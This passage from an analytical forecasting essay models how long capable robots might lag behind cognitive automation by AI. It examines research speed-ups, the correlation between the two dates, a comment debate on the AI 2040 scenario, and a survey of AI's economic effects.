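Gradual help matters most when T is late, because researchers benefit from it for longer. In the bottom right case, they finish the designs in a little over seven years, almost three years before cognitive automation. AI would then have helped finish robotics research before it could do all the work of an accountant or a lawyer. This is possible, though it sounds odd, if robotics needs the skills that AI acquires first.

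The exponential path may assume too much speed-up in the years before T. Specialized robot models haven't yet started improving faster, so the current speed-up could stay near 1 for years and then rise steeply just before T. The results would then be closer to the columns for sudden help.

Early help from AI also changes how much T matters. If AI makes research p times as fast as today's pace before T and s times as fast afterward, delaying T by a year delays physical automation by 1 − p/s years. With p at 1.5 and s at 2.42, the delay is only 0.38 years. If p equals s, the date of cognitive automation has no effect on the date of physical automation. This could happen if labs run short of test equipment well before T, so that the last improvements in AI give them ideas they can't test.

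### When the two dates share a cause

Forecasters often draw T and D independently and add them. This leaves out two effects, which work in opposite directions.

Shared causes, such as better learning algorithms or a large increase in investment, tend to make T earlier and the lag shorter. But an earlier T also gives engineers less time to work on robotics before T, which tends to make the lag longer.

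The net effect depends on the correlation between T and D, written ρ. If both are roughly normally distributed, each year by which T changes moves the expected date of physical automation by

1 + ρ × σ_D/σ_T

years, where the two σ's are the standard deviations of D and T. Take the earlier example, with 10 years for D and 5 years for T. With no correlation, the date of physical automation moves one year for each year of T. With a correlation of 0.5, it moves two years, and its standard deviation rises from 11 years to 13. With a correlation of −0.5, it doesn't move at all on average, as with a separate schedule for robots, and the standard deviation falls to about 9.

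Independence is therefore a fairly strong assumption, because it requires the two effects to cancel out. If common causes dominate, assuming independence also underestimates the probability of extreme outcomes.

The research model already accounts for the time engineers have before T, but it still omits the common causes unless the modeler also links T to the speed-up or to the amount of research left.

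Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, learning algorithms work well for everything, so T is 4 and the speed-up is 11.2. In the other, they work less well, so T is 10 and the speed-up is 2.42. Good robot designs are ready in 5.4 years in the first world and 14.1 years in the second. A modeler who drew T and the speed-up independently would give a 50% chance to designs arriving in about 11 years, which happens in neither world. The modeler would also put the chance of designs within six years at 25%, when it should be 50%.

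### The argument under AI 2040

This question came up in July 2026 in the comments on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project recommends this course and thinks superintelligence would otherwise come in 2030. Even with negotiated limits on robot production, the scenario's world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months, which requires a great deal of physical work.

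One reader asked what would happen if capable robots came long after cognitive automation, and worried that the scenario might depend on a circular assumption. In the scenario, robots build the infrastructure for more computing, and that computing produces the AI progress that makes the robots possible.

Someone who wrote as "we" on behalf of the scenario's team, and so was apparently one of its authors, replied that the robots are "correlated with the AI R&D automation thing". Anyone who believes companies are close to fully automating AI research should also think those companies are probably close to having robots that can reliably build and run power plants, chip factories and mines.

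A commenter who has spent a lot of time in industrial environments disagreed, arguing that factory problems are never as simple as outsiders think and that even basic jobs often need specialists. Folding sheet metal, for example, is "brutally difficult" for machine learning. The commenter also argued that permits, raw materials and logistics would add years even in a very aggressive case, and would expect a large industrial robotics company founded today to take until 2040 to mature.

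The two dates are probably correlated, as claimed in the reply, but correlation isn't enough to support the reply's conclusion. If D were known to be exactly 16 years, the dates of cognitive and physical automation would be perfectly correlated and still 16 years apart. For robots to be close as well, there must be either little research left at T or a large speed-up, and the reply contains no argument for either.

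The industrial commenter's objections support different parts of a model. The difficulty of handling sheet metal is evidence that a lot of research remains. Permits and logistics are evidence of delays that more researchers can't shorten, which is a stronger argument against a quick robot economy. The need for specialists is weaker evidence about the years after T, because AI would have much of their knowledge, although perhaps not what they learned by handling the metal.

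The commenter also cites SpaceX, which was founded in 2002 and was only now reaching its public offering, and Uber, which took from 2009 to 2023 to become profitable. These dates measure financial success, which can come long after the technology works. SpaceX, for example, put a rocket into orbit in 2008. Like the histories of Waymo and Starship, these timelines also show how fast companies moved when people did the engineering.

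The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a skeptic can accept that AI will speed up robotics research and still expect robots at about the time the commenter suggests. With T at 4, a speed-up of 2.42 and three years of production, physical automation arrives 13.6 years from now, in mid-2040.

### Scenarios that bundle robots with AI

Some forecasting questions build in a relation between the two dates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) describes three scenarios for the end of 2030, each defined by progress in research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Its survey, run with help from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the general public how likely each scenario was.

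| Scenario | Freelance software jobs | Household robots | Average probability given by economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of those that take a person a day | Load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | 39% |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | Load dishwashers in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | 47% |
| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Clean up in any home in the world and fix plumbing problems on the way | 14% |

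None of the scenarios combines rapid progress in software with slow progress in robots, which is what a long robotics lag would produce. Karger and colleagues recognized that respondents might expect uneven progress and told them to choose the best overall match. A respondent who was sure that AI would outperform every programmer by 2030, while robots still struggled with dishwashers, had to decide which mismatch mattered less.

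The 14% is therefore neither the probability of cognitive automation by 2030 nor the probability of capable robots. It also isn't evidence that economists expect the two together, because the survey included no scenario with one but not the other.

AI may already be progressing faster in coding than in robotics. Binder reported in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. A few months later, language models controlling a simulated humanoid could still barely load a dishwasher. Specialized robots may do better, but the gap suggests that a single scale from slow to rapid is a poor way to describe progress in both areas.

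The scenarios describe what AI can do at a reasonable cost, not how widely people use it. The rapid scenario removes much of the design lag in robotics by 2030 but doesn't specify how long the production lag lasts. That helps explain why the median economist expects growth of only about 3.3% a year up to 2030 even in that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that some economists pointed to the many years it takes to build power plants, data centers and robot factories.

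Bundling also affects the survey's finding about why experts disagree. Karger and colleagues conclude that long-run economic forecasts differ mostly because experts disagree about the effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagree about the rate of AI progress. But everyone forecasting growth in the rapid scenario must assume capable robots. Those forecasts therefore can't reflect disagreement about the design lag, and disagreement about how quickly factories can build the robots counts as disagreement about economic effects.

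In one survey question that treats robots separately, respondents give the probability that, by the end of 2030, people can buy a household robot that does at least four of five chores as well as a typical person, with more than 99% reliability. Comparing the answers with the scenario probabilities would show whether people who expect fast AI also expect good robots. It wouldn't show how much any one person's robot forecast would change if they learned that AI had advanced quickly, which is the correlation needed for a model.

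### A fixed minimum plus research

Some parts of the lag respond to AI research and others barely do, so a modeler can combine the two structures:

robotics lag = M + (H − T)/s

M is a fixed minimum time for the waits that neither AI nor money can remove, such as some approvals, building the first factories, and durability tests that engineers can't speed up. The other term is the research model's design lag. The earlier example with three years of production fits this formula with M = 3.

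The formula applies when the fixed waits come after the research. If the two can run at the same time, the lag is whichever is longer. With three years of fixed waits and 1.4 years of research, the lag is 3 years instead of 4.4.

Two modelers can agree on the total delay even if one expects long fixed waits and fast research and the other expects short fixed waits and slow research.

| | Long waits, fast research | Short waits, slow research |
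|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum, M | 8 years | 3 years |
| Speed-up, s | 11.2 | 2.42 |
| Lag if T = 4 | 9.4 years | 9.6 years |
| Lag if T = 10 | 8.9 years | 7.1 years |
| Years saved by doubling the speed-up, if T = 4 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The modeler who expects long waits could replace the formula with a fixed lag of nine years and lose very little accuracy. A fixed lag would mislead the other modeler, whose lag shrinks by two and a half years if T moves to 10 and by more than three years if research goes twice as fast.

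A fixed lag is therefore a good approximation when M makes up most of the total, either because the waits are long or because AI finishes the research quickly. The research model is enough on its own when M is small compared with the time AI needs for research. If M is small and the speed-up is close to 1, the separate schedule is good enough, since robots arrive at about the same time whatever happens to AI.

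The minimum, M, is easy to overstate because past delays mix fixed waits with research. Lee estimates 10 to 20 years between the first working prototype and mass use, but some of those years go to making parts cheaper and joints more durable, and H may already include that work. If a modeler sets M to 10 years based on this estimate, and four of those years are research already counted in H, the model gives a lag of 11.4 years with T at 4 and a speed-up of 11.2. Without the double counting, the lag would be 7.4 years.
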